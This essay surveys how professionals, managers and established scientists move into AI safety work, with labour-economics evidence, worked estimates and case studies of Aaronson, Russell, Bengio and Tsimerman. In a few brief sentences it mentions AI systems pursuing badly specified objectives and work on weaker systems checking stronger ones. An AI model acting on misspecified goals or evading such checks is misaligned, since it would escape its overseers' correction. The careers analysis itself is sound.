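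How much a manager needs to know about AI safety depends on their function. The two organisations behind the April 2026 estimate of fellowship places distinguish "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft ops", such as programme and talent management. For hard ops, they think experienced professionals with no AI safety context are usually good enough. They think soft ops requires mission alignment and a detailed picture of the field, because the work involves deciding which people and projects deserve support. The organisations train people for soft ops, so they may have an interest in this view, but the literature review made the same distinction.

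| Function | Context needed at the start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, payroll, employment law, charity compliance | Little | The rules are much the same for any nonprofit. |
| General counsel who negotiates with labs | Some | METR requires a working knowledge of how labs operate. |
| Head of operations in a small organisation | Some | One person does many jobs, and a few of them involve judgments about the field. |
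| Research manager | Disputed | One employer thought that a good project manager would struggle without a research background. Another thought seniority mattered more. |
| Programme or talent manager | Much | The manager chooses people and projects. |
| Grantmaker | Much | Spotting a weak proposal requires knowledge of the field and its people. |

An accountant in a large organisation can spend all their time on accounts, but in one with eight staff they may also plan a retreat for researchers and answer questions from funders. Almost every operations job therefore requires some familiarity with the field.

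The study of organisations also found that nonprofit experience was the strongest hiring signal for operations, ahead of experience in AI safety or general professional experience. This finding comes from a single participant, although that person had done more hiring than anyone else in the sample. It is plausible because nonprofits have legal obligations, funding cycles and working habits that companies do not. A company's finance director, for example, may never have had to keep a donor's grant for one project separate from other funds. Yordanos Asmare, who leads people operations at FAR.AI, had spent more than a decade in recruitment and operations for venture capital, startups and non-governmental organisations, according to BlueDot Impact. MATS also preferred a general counsel who knew nonprofits, but would consider one with strong corporate experience.

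Some management experience transfers badly. One participant in the study was used to judging work by revenue and product performance, and found no equivalent at the new employer. Knowledge of local rules can lose its value too. One of the study's authors had set up operations and finance for small businesses in former Soviet countries, and found that this experience did not transfer directly to nonprofit operations in Britain, the EU or the US. His experience of managing people was not enough for research or programme management either.

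Other managers come from professions that are barely recognised in the field. In the sequel, someone with about 15 years' senior experience of digital products said that AI safety organisations could not think of a use for those skills. People from other industries made similar complaints about strategic communications. A product manager will probably do better to offer a specific service, such as finding out what researchers need from a piece of evaluation software, than to wait for a vacancy with the right title.

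### How long it takes to learn the context

Several participants in the study of organisations thought that, for most generalist jobs, a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks. Professional judgment and contacts outside the field take years to build, so they thought employers should hire for experience and teach the context afterwards. Their best example was a senior professional, new to AI safety, whom one organisation hired to deal with outside institutions. This person learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more effective.

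A reader who used to run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that anyone could learn so quickly without a great deal of individual mentoring, which he thought nobody provided, or teaching materials that do not yet exist. He suspected that people who believed otherwise had low standards. He explained that people in AI safety see the problem in very different ways, and that it is easy to reduce their views to a few bullet points and think one has understood them, a mistake he had made himself. For example, a newcomer can learn in an afternoon that some people want to halt AI development while others want to make it safer from inside the labs, but it takes much longer to learn to predict what each group would think of a new proposal.

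The sceptic also worried about promotion. An employer who hires someone with little grasp of strategy may have to limit how far that person can rise, which could cause resentment. That might be acceptable for an accountant who is happy to remain one, but another organisation might see AI safety experience on the accountant's CV and offer a job that requires much more context. He admitted he had little management experience, and he gave no examples of outsiders who had failed.

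The more detailed cases support him on mentoring. Weil learned the technical background in a summer, but he had a mentor and had known about the problem for years. The woman who wrote the literature review had organised effective altruism groups, which she considers the closest outside experience to building up the AI safety field. She still found the move into that work long and difficult, and could not imagine managing it without something like her six-month fellowship, which gave her a mentor.

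These people wanted to set their own direction or shape the field, whereas the successful outsider in the study dealt with institutions, where outside experience matters most. A few weeks may well be enough for a finance director or someone whose colleagues make the strategic decisions. Several months with a mentor seems more realistic for a programme manager who selects people and projects. That would use scarce supervision, but teaching an experienced manager about the field should take less of a senior colleague's time than teaching a graduate both the field and how to manage.

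Nobody has tested either view systematically. A fair test would compare experienced outsiders with less experienced insiders in the same kind of job. Both groups could assess a set of old project proposals in their first week, after six weeks and after six months, and explain how people with different views of AI risk would respond to each. Judges would assess the answers without knowing who wrote them, and employers would record how many hours of mentoring each person received. The test would also compare ordinary professional work, such as a budget or a hiring plan, where the outsiders ought to do better.

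The sceptic would expect the outsiders to sound fluent after six weeks but still misjudge the proposals. Judges from inside the field might reward answers they agreed with, so it would help to include projects whose results are already known. Few organisations hire enough managers to run such a test alone, so several would have to pool their results. A single employer could still learn something by asking a new manager, after six weeks, to describe each side of a real strategic disagreement, then asking the people on each side whether the manager had described their position correctly.

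## Retraining from scratch or applying existing expertise

People who stay in their own profession may need only weeks or months of study. Others consider a much bigger change, such as getting a degree in machine learning or public policy, before they apply for anything.

One of three broad choices is to keep the same profession and change the subject it is applied to. For example, a web engineer who joins the AI Security Institute would still write software for other people to use, and might add a feature to Inspect that lets a model run code safely in a sandbox. A manager late in a career in another industry became operations director at MATS in June 2025. According to *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025), the manager's search involved continually testing where existing strengths would do the most good.

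People can also add a bridging skill, meaning enough knowledge of a second subject to do their own job in a new setting. The AI Security Institute told applicants for its security engineering team that they did not need to be career security specialists. It wanted good engineers who think like attackers and would deepen their knowledge of security over the following years. Similarly, a lawyer might learn how model evaluations work in order to negotiate agreements about them. Another bridging skill is solving real problems with AI. Learning to do this is the main practical advice in 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, and most readers can probably do it in their current job.

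People can also start again in a new profession, like a lawyer who takes a technical degree and then applies for engineering jobs. This route takes the longest, and it puts them in competition with people who have done technical work since they were 20.

### Why the distance of a move matters

Gathmann and Schönberg (2008) argued in *How General is Human Capital?* that many skills are tied to tasks, and so fit neither of the groups economists have traditionally used: general skills, which are useful in any job, and specific skills, which lose their value when a worker leaves a firm or occupation. Suppose every job is a mixture of analytical and manual work. Someone who moves from a job that is 75 per cent analytical to one that is 50 per cent analytical can still use three-quarters of the skill they have built up, because the two mixtures differ by 25 percentage points. Someone who moves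 from purely analytical to purely manual work can use none of it.

To measure real occupations, they used surveys that asked German employees which of 19 tasks they performed, such as teaching, repairing or negotiating. For each occupation they listed the share of workers who did each task, and then compared the lists:

distance between A and B = 1 − Σ(aⱼ × bⱼ) / √(Σaⱼ² × Σbⱼ²)

Here aⱼ is the share of workers in occupation A who perform task j, and bⱼ is the share in occupation B. The distance is 0 if the two occupations have the same mix of tasks and 1 if they have no tasks in common. Paper-pulp workers and printers were closest, at 0.002, while bankers and unskilled construction workers were furthest apart.

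Gathmann and Schönberg combined these distances with social security records covering the careers of more than 100,000 workers. They calculated that a graduate who lost a job after ten years in an occupation would lose 12.3 per cent of their pay by moving to a similar occupation and 30.1 per cent by moving to a distant one. The true losses would be larger, because the calculation left out the value of being in an occupation that suited the worker. In the published version, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) attributed up to 52 per cent of wage growth to task-specific skills. They also found that people make shorter moves as they gain experience, as one would expect if each year in a profession increases the pay they would lose by making a distant move.

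How much of a person's expertise carries over to a new job depends more on the skills the job uses than on its industry. In *Human capital specificity*, Poletaev and Robinson found that when American workers lost their jobs, their pay losses followed changes in their mix of skills more closely than changes of industry or job title. By this measure, a lawyer who moves from drug regulation to AI regulation makes only a small change, much smaller than that of a lawyer at an AI company who becomes a machine-learning engineer there.

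Later work showed that the direction of a move matters as well as its distance. *Skill Mismatch and the Costs of Job Displacement* (Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold, 2015) separately measured how much a worker has to learn for a new job and how much existing skill the job leaves unused, both in years of schooling. The study followed about 12,000 Germans who lost their jobs in closures and mass layoffs, and compared each with a similar worker who had not.

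| Kind of move | New skills needed | Old skills left unused | What happened to earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a more demanding job | 1.9 years | 0.2 years | 7.6 per cent lower on average over 15 years, but caught up after about seven |
| To a less demanding job | 0.2 years | 1.7 years | 22.7 per cent lower on average, and still behind after 15 years |
| To a job with very different demands | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | No worse than for people who moved between similar jobs |

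So workers who had to learn a lot did not necessarily lose much pay. Those who lost the most had moved to jobs that left much of their old skill unused. Robinson (2018), in *Occupational Mobility, Occupation Distance, and Specific Human Capital*, also found that pay losses depended strongly on both the distance between occupations and the direction of the move. A lawyer who becomes a junior engineer has a lot to learn and also leaves a lot of skill unused, so the last row of the table is probably the closest match. It suggests a real but not disastrous loss of pay.

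The workers chose their new jobs, so those who moved up may have been more able to begin with. Neffke and colleagues warned about this in a 2022 revision. The published version, *Skill mismatch and the costs of job displacement* (2024), concluded that the mismatch itself caused the differences in earnings.

The findings on lost pay come from people in Germany and the United States who were forced out of their jobs before modern AI existed. Pay is also a poor guide to usefulness in a field with many nonprofits. A corporate lawyer may take a large pay cut at a charity while using all their skills. The studies support the general claim that people lose out when their skills go unused, but they don't show how much a lawyer would lose by moving into AI safety.

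### A lawyer's choice in numbers

A simple formula brings together the things that matter most:

contribution = yearly output × working years left after training × chance of getting a role

A lawyer with 15 years' experience could either study AI for three months and then look for legal work in AI safety, or take a two-year technical degree and then look for engineering or research work. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

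If one unit of output is what an experienced lawyer in AI safety achieves in a year, the same person achieves 0.7 units a year as a newly qualified engineer. Their chance of getting a role is 15 per cent as a lawyer and 25 per cent as an engineer, because there are many more technical jobs than legal ones.

No study has measured these chances, but a rough check on the lower one is possible. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, the 2026 study of people making the move, includes the post that drew 670 applications. If all applicants were equally likely to be hired, someone who applied for 100 posts like that would have a 14 per cent chance of getting at least one job. A well-qualified lawyer should have better odds on each application, but will not find 100 suitable vacancies.

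The number of working years left depends on when the person plans to retire and when AI changes the work so much that the training loses its value. If AI does this in five years, the lawyer who studies for three months has 4.75 years left and contributes 1 × 4.75 × 0.15 = 0.71 units. A lawyer who takes the degree has three years left and contributes 0.7 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.53 units.

| Years until AI changes the work | Three months' study, then legal work | Two-year degree, then technical work | How many times better the technical option must be to break even |
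|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 2.96 | 3.15 | 1.10 |

The last column compares only the working time that each option leaves, so it does not depend on the invented outputs and chances. For the degree to be the better option with three years left, yearly output multiplied by the chance of a role would have to be 2.75 times as high with the degree as without it. With 20 years left, it would have to be only 10 per cent higher. On the numbers chosen here it is about 17 per cent higher, so the degree is the better option only if the lawyer has more than 12.5 years left.

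Few people who work on AI would now assume they have that long. In the interview *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (Qureshi, 2026), Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, set out scenarios ranging from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He cited an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic of a 60 per cent chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. A lawyer who started a two-year degree in January 2027 would finish at about that time. Todd does not think everyone should plan for the shortest timeline, since a new graduate and a senior official have very different things to offer now. He also thinks people without a background in AI can move into many of the roles within a few months. He had a book of careers advice to promote, though, and many of the experienced people interviewed in 2026 had been trying for longer than a few months.

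Most of what the formula leaves out counts against the degree. It omits the time spent looking for work. If each search takes a year, someone with three years left has no time to work after the degree, while the lawyer who studied for three months still has 1.75 years. The formula also treats every year's work as equally valuable. Someone who thinks work in the next three years matters twice as much, because early decisions about AI will be hard to reverse, would add the figures in the three-year row to those in the rows below it. The legal option then scores slightly higher even with 20 years left.

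However, a newly qualified engineer would improve with practice, so 0.7 units may be too low for the later years. AI may also affect the two professions at different times, and it won't necessarily make either worthless all at once. Todd gives the example of radiologists. AI has become good at reading scans, but that takes up only about a third of their time, and their employment has risen. Someone who already knows the parts of a job that AI cannot do may become more valuable for a while. This probably helps the experienced lawyer more than the new engineer, whose first tasks tend to be routine.

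A bridging skill is much easier to justify than a degree. Suppose the lawyer studies for six months instead of three and learns to read evaluation results and question the people who produced them. With five years left, the extra three months are worthwhile if they raise the chance of a legal role from 15 per cent to 16 per cent. With three years left, the chance needs to rise only to 16.5 per cent.

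### Four people who made the choice

The formula assumes that people know how long their training will take and whether the jobs exist. Four people who wrote about their own moves into AI safety did not always know these things.

A philosophy graduate in Canada had worked as a software developer for about five years and was burnt out by early 2023. They had noticed that machine-learning researchers and policymakers often misunderstood each other, and wanted to help each group understand the other. They took a master's programme, many of whose graduates had interesting policy jobs, won scholarships, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises and completed a government internship. They also sent a senior official regular summaries of safety research. After graduating, they applied for every government job that seemed related to technology policy, and to every organisation with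 vacancies that was connected with the International AI Safety Report. They got no interviews and gave up about a year after the internship.

The training seems to have gone well. Officials and doctoral students said the developer sounded highly qualified. But Canada had few such jobs, and government spending was under pressure. On one application form, the developer had no good answer to a question about the most impactful area of AI governance they had worked on. No employer had advertised for someone to interpret between researchers and officials, and an employer has to notice a misunderstanding before paying someone to clear it up. Searching for vacancies before enrolling might have shown how few there were.

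It is less clear that the developer should have stayed in software. Five years' experience would have counted towards engineering jobs in AI safety, but many of those jobs are in London or California, and someone who can no longer bear to write code will not do it well. The developer had always been stronger in the humanities, enjoyed being good at something again and did not expect to regret the attempt.

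Jay Bailey, a software engineer from Brisbane, at first retrained in the wrong direction but later corrected this. He got a place at MATS, where he was surrounded by people who hoped to solve the whole alignment problem, and spent much of his time trying to improve his mathematics. He later considered this a mistake, since he was never going to catch up with people who had mathematics degrees and had competed in international olympiads. He then turned to interpretability and applied to MATS again. During a two-week trial project, he could not keep up with a younger teammate and dropped out. By then he had accepted six months' funding for interpretability research.

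Bailey made himself useful on that project by going back to engineering. His collaborator, Joseph Bloom, was much better at research and perhaps somewhat better at engineering too. Bailey used an example from economics to explain why he could still help. Suppose that in a week Bloom can do five units of research or two of engineering, while Bailey can do one unit of either. If Bailey spends two weeks on research, the project gains two units. If he spends them on engineering that Bloom would otherwise have to do, he frees Bloom for a week, which is enough for five units of research. Economists call this comparative advantage, meaning that the person who is worse at everything should do the work where they are least far behind.

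Bailey then applied for jobs in evaluations, where he could use both his engineering skills and his knowledge of language models. The body that became the AI Security Institute hired him, and he stayed for 18 months. He is now head of technology and standards at Arcadia Impact, which maintains a library of evaluations for the institute. The linear algebra he had studied during his detour helped him with interpretability, although he had learned it in more depth than he needed. Learning about language models was a good way for an engineer to move into AI safety, whereas advanced mathematics would have taken him into a different profession.

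Another senior software developer decided in 2022 to become a research engineer and expected to be working at an AI lab within six months, but it took far longer. The developer had to emigrate that summer because of the war between Russia and Ukraine, and did not yet read English fast enough to get through the research literature. They also spent too much time on theory, although their strengths were practical. In 2023 they put 453 hours into a single ambitious project, which led to a workshop paper. They concluded that they should have stopped months earlier, published what they had, and moved on.

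Their best result came from work much closer to their old job. They spent a few hours on each of two applications to a UK government scheme that paid outsiders to build evaluations, and about three weeks building one of the evaluations, which won a bounty. They thought this achieved more than the much longer training programmes they had taken. They later worked as an independent research engineer, and now advise beginners to choose projects that take one or two months and to spend 40 per cent of their time on practice instead of 10.

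On this account, a bad estimate of training time can matter a lot. If someone with five years left needs two years of training instead of six months, their working time falls from 4.5 years to three, and their expected contribution falls by a third. People new to a profession are poorly placed to estimate how long it takes to learn, so it would be sensible to redo the comparison with the training time doubled.

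Alex Irpan kept most of his skills when he moved to the safety team at Google DeepMind in 2024, after eight years in robotics. A colleague had told him he was staying in robotics because research rewards specialists, and Irpan agreed that this was a reason not to leave. But he expected problems that roboticists already knew to come up elsewhere in AI, such as getting systems to work in the real world and not only on a benchmark. He had also always cared more about how agents learn to behave than about the hardware. He planned to choose projects that used his experience while he caught up on what he didn't know.

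Irpan had followed AI safety for years, but in the early 2010s the research was very theoretical and would not have suited him. By 2024 there was plenty of experimental work that did. The field had moved towards his skills, so he had less retraining to do. He also stayed at the same company and had savings or other security to fall back on if the move failed. He wrote about the move as it happened, so he could explain why it was a good decision but not how it turned out. Professors who change topic face a similar choice, but they also have a research group and a reputation to consider.

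These four people chose to write about their experiences and could all program, so they are a poor guide to how lawyers or managers would fare. Their experiences show that a job title is a bad measure of how far a new role is from someone's existing skills. Irpan changed fields but kept doing similar work, while Bailey stayed in technical work but chose mathematics far from his strengths.

### When starting again makes sense

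The best reason to retrain is that the existing profession has almost no jobs in AI safety. If the lawyer's chance of a legal role were 2 per cent instead of 15, ten years would yield only 0.20 units, compared with 1.40 with the technical degree. Some professions may already be in this position. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an interviewee with ten years' experience in product management said that people had advised them to build something to prove themselves, but that nobody could say what kind of project would count.

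Even then, it is worth checking whether the employer needs someone to do the same tasks under another job title. A product manager may not find a product to manage, but could run research projects. One person who had led product managers in finance became a research manager at MATS in January 2025.

Retraining is also unavoidable in work that has no established profession. Nobody has 20 years' experience of finding out whether a language model is hiding its intentions, or of explaining what its internal calculations represent. Everyone who does this work had to learn it recently, so someone who starts at 40 is not as far behind as they would be in medicine or law. Some people have much less to learn than others, though. A physicist who has analysed noisy data for years already knows a good deal about designing experiments, while most lawyers would have to learn this as well as programming.

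Retraining for such work does not always require a degree. The UK institute's red-team post, *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, is open to people at every level from junior to principal. It requires a research project, which an experienced engineer may be able to complete in a few months, in a fellowship or independently. A degree may be a more realistic route for a lawyer who cannot yet program, but it would lead into the most crowded part of the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS have risen about 20-fold in three years.

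Some people should leave their profession because they were never well suited to it. In Gathmann and Schönberg's model, a worker gains from a distant move if the new occupation suits them enough better to make up for the skills they lose, or if it rewards experience more. A mediocre and unhappy lawyer who has written software for pleasure since childhood might produce 0.4 units a year in legal work and 1.2 as an engineer. With the same chances of a role as before, the degree would be the better choice even with three years left, by 0.30 units to 0.17. Such a person should have some evidence of talent before enrolling, such as working software that other people use, because boredom with an old job is easily mistaken for aptitude for a new one.

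Old skills can also become useful again later. In the German data, people who had moved to jobs with very different demands gradually found work that used more of what they already knew. Eleven to 15 years after they lost their jobs, their unused skill had fallen by about 40 per cent. A lawyer who becomes an engineer might eventually write technical standards or investigate incidents for a regulator, where few people would have both kinds of training. That is a good reason for a 35-year-old who expects AI to develop slowly to consider the degree, but it is of little use to someone with five years left.

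## Established scientists who redirect their research

A tenured professor can move into AI safety by choosing a different research problem, while a software engineer generally has to find another employer. The obstacles for professors are their ties to their old research, including grants, students and a reputation that took decades to build.

### From one paper to a new institute

A scientist can start with a single project and change nothing else. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, co-wrote a 2025 paper about "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity (Nichols, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). At the University of Texas at Austin, a linguist, a philosopher and a computer scientist lead an initiative on alignment. In November 2025 it won a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly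 called Open Philanthropy (UT Austin, *Cross-Cutting Themes*).

A sabbatical or leave is a bigger step, and the best documented example is Scott Aaronson's. Aaronson works at the same university on quantum computing and computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Readers of his blog had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. According to his June 2022 post *OpenAI!*, he replied that he would need a technical question he might be able to answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He said he had a terrible record of working on things because he felt he should. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, read the exchange and asked if he was serious.

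Aaronson arranged to spend a year at OpenAI, mostly from his home in Texas. He kept 30 per cent of his time for his quantum research centre, students and postdocs, and planned to return to full-time teaching afterwards. He began without a project, but after a week of meetings with safety researchers he had a few candidates, such as how a weaker system could check the behaviour of a stronger one. When a reader suggested that AI was a young person's field, he answered that he was only 41 and would be doing the same kind of theory as before in a new domain, not writing machine-learning code.

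Five months later, in a lecture on AI safety, Aaronson (2022) still introduced himself as a quantum computing person. But he had formed his own view of the field, and he discussed with AXRP (2023) what he called "reform" alignment. His leave also grew longer; he was still away when The Texas Orator (2024) interviewed him that January, and World Science Festival's *Scott Aaronson* gives the total as two years.

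His work included a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that would show whether a model had written a piece of text. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared losing customers, he told a reader. Google DeepMind released something very similar. A visiting professor may solve a company's problem and still have no say in whether the company uses the solution.

Aaronson then redirected part of his research group. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he announced that he would build up a team of students and postdocs in Austin to work on theory motivated by alignment. Two doctoral students and several undergraduates had already started. He also wanted the group to act as a sort of consulting shop, to which anyone in the field could bring a theoretical problem. The group kept working on quantum computing, and he continued to apply for grants in that field.

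Stuart Russell redirected his research more completely. He had co-written the standard textbook on AI, and in 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that his own field was wrong to build machines that pursue a fixed objective, because a very capable machine will pursue it even if engineers specified it badly. He wanted machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Russell had worked on inferring goals from behaviour since the 1990s, so he could apply that research to the new problem.

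Some scientists leave the university altogether. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, moved to Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland said on the podcast Manifold that the theory connects the internal structure of a neural network with the geometry of its loss landscape, which describes how the network's errors change as its weights change. The theory relies on algebraic geometry, which Murfet already knew, so he kept many of his tools when he changed subject.

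Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning, went furthest. He has said that ChatGPT changed his mind about how soon the dangers might arrive, and that thinking about his children and grandchild made it hard to carry on as before. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build an AI system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own, partly to check the actions of AI agents. Founding an organization like this requires raising money and hiring staff as well as changing topic, and few scientists have the standing to do that quickly.

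### Changing the research or changing the message

Some scientists known for turning to AI safety have not changed what they study. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in May 2023, aged 75. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He has since given many interviews and speeches but has not started a safety research programme. Bengio and Russell have campaigned in public as well as redirecting their research. Aaronson's change has mainly been in his research.

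These kinds of contribution require different things. Hinton's warnings get attention because of his work in his old field, so he didn't need to retrain. They also did him little harm academically, since he was near the end of his career and had no young researchers whose jobs depended on his next grant. A less famous professor who only speaks out will probably have less influence, because there are already many warnings and journalists prefer to quote prizewinners.

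Ordinary academics can still influence people who know them. In *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an academic mathematician described talking to colleagues and students about the risk of an AI catastrophe. By the writer's own count, about 20 of them had come to put the risk above 5 per cent. The writer thought this worked because these people already trusted the writer, and expected approaching distant acquaintances or writing publicly to be riskier and less effective. The writer does not say how many of the 20 then did anything differently.

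### Since AI began to solve famous problems

Mathematicians now have a reason to move that has little to do with safety. Tsimerman had thought about this before most of his colleagues. In a post on X, reported in the Chinese news outlet 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that he spent almost all his time solving problems, and that his main research area would disappear if anyone proved the general form of the Zilber–Pink conjecture. He also called the search for new problems disorienting and draining.

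Tsimerman had been preparing to move for some time. Cohen (2026) reports in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI* that he stopped taking graduate students who were not engaging with AI, because he was unsure what future mathematics had. On 23 July 2026 he received the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, and announced that he was going to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Cohen describes this as a leave of absence, though some reports said he was leaving the university or giving up mathematics. Tsimerman hopes to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to study AI systems. He told the *Toronto Star* that a machine-learning lab was the best place for him to do this.

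One of the largest results came later, in September 2026, when people and AI together solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids that carried a million-dollar prize. A week later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again, and that he no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about careers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reported grief and anger among mathematicians, and a desperate search for new ideas.

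Many of them are moving to AI companies, but not necessarily to work on safety. The mathematician on LessWrong wrote that people who had run leading research groups for decades were going to OpenAI without having thought about catastrophic risk at all. The mathematician mainly hoped to stop colleagues from accidentally speeding up AI, and thought recruiting them to alignment would be much harder. One person who replied was leaving mathematical physics for AI safety, but was a postdoc rather than an established scientist. Tsimerman remains the clearest senior case of 2026, and he made his decision before the autumn.

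More mathematicians would help only if the field has problems that suit them. Several people who replied to the post were doubtful. They recalled that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, had presented alignment as mathematics in the early 2010s and tried to turn parts of it into attractive puzzles. One commenter thought many of those problems were too vague or too hard to solve. Aaronson has heard a better argument for theory from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Sutskever's argument is that most AI engineering can rely on trying something and seeing that it works, but that isn't enough for safety, so it matters what people can prove.

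Another person who replied, a mathematician, had written a survey paper inviting other mathematicians into the field. While writing it, the mathematician used Claude and GPT to generate more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research areas, then published them for others to work on. These make a first project easy to find, though somebody still has to judge which of the machine-written problems matter.

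### What a professor stands to lose

A professor who changes topic but stays at the university keeps tenure. A professor who takes leave usually keeps it too, although universities tend to limit leave to a year or two. One who resigns at 50 may never get another permanent post.

Scientists who change fields can find it hard to protect their students. A doctoral student halfway through a thesis on quantum algorithms needs a supervisor who still follows that field, and will later need references from people in it. When Aaronson went to OpenAI, he worried most about the students who had been counting on his course in quantum information. He kept 30 per cent of his time for his old work, which protected his existing students but left him less time to learn the new subject.

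Grants can keep scientists in their old field or help them leave it. Most pay for a particular piece of research, and postdocs' salaries depend on them, so they normally tie a group to its old topic. But for Aaronson, the new subject had the more dependable funding. When he announced his alignment grant, he was unsure whether he would get public money for quantum theory, because the US National Science Foundation had just halved its graduate fellowships.

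A year of reading also produces few papers, and colleagues who stay in their field may be publishing faster than before. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study of 41 million papers in which researchers who used AI to write advanced faster in their careers and published over three times as many articles as those who did not. Appointment and grant committees that count papers will notice the difference.

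Moving into AI safety can also hurt a scientist's standing among peers. Tsimerman's move drew harsh criticism, according to Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik*. A machine-learning professor compared it to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. Aaronson admitted that he had kept his distance from AI risk until systems such as GPT-3 made the subject respectable. He thought this was justified because he knew of almost no research programme that had succeeded for decades against the opposition of mainstream science, but he acknowledged that this reasoning might be self-serving. Scientists who move now face less ridicule than Aaronson would have in 2010.

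### The pivot penalty

Ryan Hill, Dashun Wang, Benjamin Jones and others measured one of these losses in *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), which examined millions of papers and patents to see what happens when people move away from their earlier work. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those the same researcher had cited before. Gathmann and Schönberg had used the same formula for occupations, with tasks in place of journals.

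If half of a professor's past citations went to journal A and half to journal B, and a new paper cites A and C equally, the distance is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5. This is halfway between 0, for an unchanged mix of journals, and 1, for an entirely new one.

The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. Among papers from 2020, 7.4 per cent of those closest to the researcher's earlier work were in the top 5 per cent by citations for their field and year, compared with 2.2 per cent of those furthest from it. This gap has grown over five decades, and it appears in nearly every field, at every career stage and with different kinds of funding and collaboration.

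The study also found a penalty among researchers whom outside events had pushed or pulled into new areas. It looked at this group to test whether the penalty arises because people change topic when their work is already going badly. Some of these researchers, for example, had moved away from their area after someone else's paper in it was retracted.

A connection to the new field may reduce the penalty, at least for beginners. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes were at a disadvantage if they were changing discipline. A reference from someone who had published in the new discipline offset roughly three-quarters of that disadvantage, although the paper describes this evidence as suggestive. Applicants who changed discipline and were admitted were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work. Doctoral admission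 is very different from a professor's citations, but established scientists can also get help from people in the new field. Aaronson's contacts included Leike at OpenAI and his former student Paul Christiano, who had helped to found OpenAI's safety team.

*Become a better you* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared scientists' later papers with their own earlier ones and found that those who moved furthest were the most likely to have increased their citations. Both results can be true. Someone whose early work attracted little notice has more reason to leave and more room to improve, and someone who moves from a small field to a large one may collect more citations for work of the same quality. The study reports a correlation, so it cannot separate these effects from any benefit of moving. The *Nature* study compares papers within a field and year and uses outside shocks, so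 it is the better guide to what scientists lose by moving.

A machine-learning professor will probably do better in AI safety than a marine biologist, although the penalty for changing fields ought to be smaller there because the field is so young that few rivals have a long head start. In early 2020, nobody was an expert on COVID-19, and papers about it were cited unusually often. Yet those by researchers from distant fields still did worse than those by researchers from nearby ones. This suggests that a new and popular subject can raise everyone's citations without removing the advantage of starting close to it.

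However, the measure suits AI safety badly. Much of the field's research first appears as online preprints and blog posts rather than in journals. The measure would show a large shift for complexity theorists who apply familiar methods to neural networks, because they would cite unfamiliar literature, but almost none for Russell if he reversed his view of what AI should aim at while citing the same conferences. Citations also measure influence on other researchers, whereas someone who switches to AI safety may care more about whether a lab or a government acts on the result.

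The penalty for moving is measured against people who stay in a field where their expertise keeps its value, but Tsimerman expected to lose his field whether or not he moved. If AI proves the theorems a mathematician would have spent the next decade on, staying is no longer the safe choice, and figures from 2020 and earlier will overstate the penalty for leaving. Those figures remain more relevant to an experimental biologist whose laboratory is still busy.

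### How much money it takes

Funders who want scientists to change direction generally offer grants on a chosen subject. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied how well this works at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million at a time for narrow topics such as children's brain tumours. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. He found that winners published more than losers and moved their work closer to the chosen topic, but that both effects faded after four to five years.

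Myers then estimated how much research funding scientists would want in return for changing topic. For each competition, he knew how much money was on offer, how closely each scientist's past work matched the topic, and who applied. If scientists ignore a large grant on an unfamiliar topic but apply for a smaller one close to their own work, he can infer from their choices how much they dislike changing. A 30 per cent change is common in the data, but Myers calculated that a scientist would want about $4 million to make one, more than any standard NIH grant offered.

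The final version of the research, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), was more encouraging for funders. It still found that switching costs were large, but also that targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, whose extra output might more than repay the additional cost.

The estimate of four million dollars is probably far too high for most people considering AI safety. Biomedical scientists have laboratories, equipment and specialised staff, which are expensive to redirect, while a mathematician mainly needs time. The estimate also describes scientists whom a funder has to persuade to move. Aaronson already wanted to work on alignment, and Open Philanthropy supported his research in Austin with $1.65 million over three years. An ecologist with a large laboratory and no particular interest in AI might well cost as much to redirect as Myers's scientists, so funders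 have reason to look first for people who already want to move.

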